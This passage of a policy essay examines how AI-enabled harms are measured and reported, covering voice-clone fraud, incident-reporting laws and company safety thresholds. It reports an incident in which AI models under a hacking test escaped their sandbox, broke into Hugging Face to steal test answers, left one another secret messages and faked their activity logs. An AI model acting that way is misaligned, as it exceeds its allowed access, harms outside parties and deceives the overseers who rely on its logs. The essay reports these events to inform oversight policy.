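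| Fraud complaints | FBI | Realized harm that victims reported |

An AI company can know that its model wrote a convincing fake invoice scam in a test, and the FBI can know that businesses lost $3 billion to such scams, but neither knows how much the model contributed to those losses.

### Voice-clone fraud in 2022 and now

Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu framework is a way to work through this problem one system and one crime at a time. Its three questions concern *plausibility* (whether the system can do the task even once), *performance* (how well, reliably and cheaply it does the task compared with other tools) and *observed use*.

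Suppose a bank had wanted to know in late 2022 whether criminals would use cloned voices to rob its customers. To test plausibility, it could have hired someone to play the criminal, clone an employee's voice with commercial software and phone a colleague. One success would have shown that the crime was plausible, but a failure would have been much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the tester might have used a poor recording or the wrong settings. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and suggest a safety margin that counts a system as able to do a task if it comes close.

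The bank could have tested performance by calling its own staff, using a cloned voice in some calls and not in others. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a similar test for email, in which companies add AI-written messages to the phishing drills they already run. The bank would also have had to estimate how much time and money a criminal would need to clone a voice. That estimate would soon have been out of date, because in January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a model that imitated a voice from a three-second recording.

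There was little evidence of observed use in 2022. The bank would have found a few news stories, such as the one about the British energy firm that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller who sounded like the boss. From those it might have expected criminals to target companies and overlooked calls to grandparents. Goldstein and Sastry describe a similar mistake from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

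Voice-clone fraud is clearly plausible, and there is some evidence on how well the clones perform. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. But those listeners were sitting calmly at a computer, and nobody was asking them for money. A frightened grandmother on a bad line may be easier to fool, though she is safe however good the clone is if she hangs up and calls her grandson back. A bank would still need to know how many scam calls succeed with a clone and how many succeed without one.

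It is also clear that criminals use cloned voices, but not how often. The FBI's AI label doesn't separate cloned voices from fake trading bots, and Gallup's figure of 12 per cent of scams covers AI of every kind. After four years, the bank would have a firm answer on plausibility, a partial answer on performance, and, on observed use, only confirmation that it happens.

Goldstein and Sastry point out that collecting more public cases can make the picture more biased if the cases nobody hears about differ from the public ones. The framework also helps only with crimes that someone has thought of. Their example of one that people might miss is using an AI system to imitate voices on air traffic control radio and cause a crash.

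### Who has to report an incident

Three laws now require, or soon will require, AI developers to report serious incidents to a government.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who reports | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models |
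| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model, which a company might have to report before anyone is hurt. Neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines are binding, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Companies report these incidents to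 officials, not to the public.

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the copy of it in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
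- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is also very high: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled $893 million, so they would have fallen short even if one fraud had caused them all. A fraud also counts only if the model commits it without meaningful human supervision. California's data will therefore leave out frauds that people commit using AI tools such as voice cloning, even if one person defrauds a thousand victims.

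That is partly deliberate, since the legislature wrote the law for catastrophes. But the law missed an event much closer to its purpose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety filters switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It was the first real test of the reporting duty, though it wasn't misuse as Anderljung and Hazell define it, because nobody had told the models to do it.

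A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED says the law covers incidents that injure people or do catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations. But the exclusion seems to cover only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Investigators from METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving the developer. But to count under the law, the deception would also have had to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't explain how to judge that.

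The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. But OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

There is little official data so far. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page where developers file their reports, gives no count of them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A first total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies didn't report serious incidents, or that the state judged that the incidents they reported didn't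 qualify.

New York's law will use much the same definitions as California's but set a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office will also be able to write detailed rules, so it could ask for more than the law lists. Illinois has passed a similar law.

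California may soon broaden its incident reporting rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to expand the safeguards in its AI safety law, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order a model shut down in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

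### Thresholds that apply before anyone is hurt

The leading AI companies also have safety frameworks, in which they say what they will do if a model becomes capable of helping to cause severe harm. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to justify any major change within 30 days, but it lets them set their own capability thresholds.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological weapons were similar. Anthropic's was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was a model that could help people with low to moderate resources enough to add to expected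 harm on a severe scale.

All three are thresholds for uplift, so they are further along the chain than a benchmark score. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a threshold for risk because it uses expected harm, which also depends on how many people would try. The company therefore has to guess that number. The companies differed more on hacking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had formal thresholds for it, while Anthropic listed it as a capability to investigate.

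A company can rarely run a large uplift trial for each new model, so it usually has to choose safeguards based on weaker evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model would help a novice make a weapon. Active Site's trial that summer found no significant uplift with models of about that generation, though it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

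The thresholds matter less if crossing one has no firm consequence. KQED reports that the latest index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. After such a change, a company can keep measuring the same things, but outsiders can no longer predict how it will respond to the results.

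### What the official reviews say is missing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes AI-enabled scams and fake sexual images as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are. It also warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world.

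There are no widely accepted ways to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend computers, or to track how those abilities change, according to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). Good measures were also lacking in the early days of the internet. The National Academies recall that companies could easily demonstrate what a new product did but not how secure it was, so security got less attention. Systematic measurement of risk became common only after some large attacks.

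A finding that something has not been reported can go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that fully autonomous cyberattacks "have not been reported", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. Hugging Face and OpenAI reported such an attack five months later.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

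*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may be stuck with rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

The main argument for acting early is speed. WannaCry spread four weeks after the tool behind it became public, and RAND's null result on hacking was out of date within months. A developer also can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. For an engineered disease, the first realized harm could be a pandemic, and by then it would be too late for a better incident database to help.

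Those who want to wait can point to many alarms that were wrong or premature. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise didn't test whether the students could have found the same information with Google. Gupta and colleagues' test of a model's teaching would have raised the alarm in three fields where their control group showed no material uplift. Acting on such alarms takes useful tools away from biologists and security testers, and people may stop listening to warnings.

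Early action can also target the wrong thing, as it might have done with encryption in the 1980s. This is a better objection than calling a danger "hypothetical", as eight members of Congress did in 2024 with the concerns behind SB 1047, California's first AI safety bill. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now says it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in defending his bill, but audits would at least have given outsiders a chance to look at OpenAI's test environment without an invitation.

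Simple arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. Let q be the chance that a warning is right, D the damage that acting on it would then prevent, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if:

q × D > C

Suppose two warnings each have a 1 in 20 chance of being right. It is worth spending up to $5 million on a warning about $100 million of fraud, and up to $50 billion on a warning about a $1 trillion pandemic.

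Waiting is also less harmful with fraud. A government that spends a year collecting data on voice clones will let some fraud happen, but it will learn from those cases and can still prevent later ones. It makes sense to wait for evidence of harm when the harm is spread over many small incidents, and to act on capability or uplift when the first incident could do enormous harm.

Nobody knows q for the enormous harms, and the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues disagreed widely even about the risk of an outbreak. With D at $1 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance would justify spending $1 million, so someone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify almost any precaution. Uplift trials and reports of failed attempts are valuable because they can narrow the range for q before a disaster happens.

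Singer and colleagues see California's law as a way out of the dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. That aim is sensible, and the published test results serve it. Incident reporting has served it badly so far, since the state decided that the best-documented AI accident of the law's first year didn't have to be reported.

### Measures between capability and harm

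Some recent proposals favour measures that would fill in the middle of the chain.

| Measure | What it would show | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Whether defences are holding | Banks, phone companies, attacked organisations |
| Cost of an attack to the attacker | Whether more people are likely to try | AI companies, independent testers |
| Time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use | How long defenders have to install a fix | Security companies, software makers |
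| Verified victims | How many people were hurt | Police, hotlines, hospitals, banks |

The attacker's cost is probably the easiest to track, because a tester can measure it without any victims. In RAND's retest, for example, an AI agent completed all the practice attacks for less than $20. Goldstein and Sastry describe a study that modelled how much a propagandist would save by using a language model. The savings depended on how much of the output was usable and how likely the propagandist was to get caught, neither of which would appear in a price list for stolen passwords or voice clones.

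The Zero Day Clock already publicly tracks the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use by attackers. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites it as evidence of how fast attackers now move. The tracker shows the mean time, which a few flaws used years after disclosure can distort. If attackers use nine flaws after one day and a tenth after ten years, the mean is about a year, but a company that took a week to install fixes would be too late for nine of the ten. The share of flaws that attackers use within a day or a week would be more helpful to the people installing the fixes.

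Success rates are the hardest to get, because no single organisation sees a whole attempt. When a scammer phones a customer with a cloned voice, the AI company may see the recording the scammer uploaded, the phone company sees the call, and the bank sees the payment. They would have to combine their records to learn what share of these calls worked, and customers might reasonably object to all three sharing data about them.

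Counting verified victims comes closest of the four to measuring what people care about. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that harm is the most important thing to measure in cybersecurity, and the most direct way to see whether policy is working. That seems right for fraud, hacking and sexual abuse, where new victims come forward every day. But hospitals and police forces would have to record whether AI was involved, using better forms than the CyberTipline's single box.

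AI companies have little reason to volunteer any of this. The company that looks hardest for misuse will find the most and appear to have the worst problem, and no outsider checks how much the others miss. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies should be able to report anonymously to a trusted third party. That would spare them some embarrassment, but if the third party didn't know which company had sent each report, it couldn't calculate incidents per user for each company.
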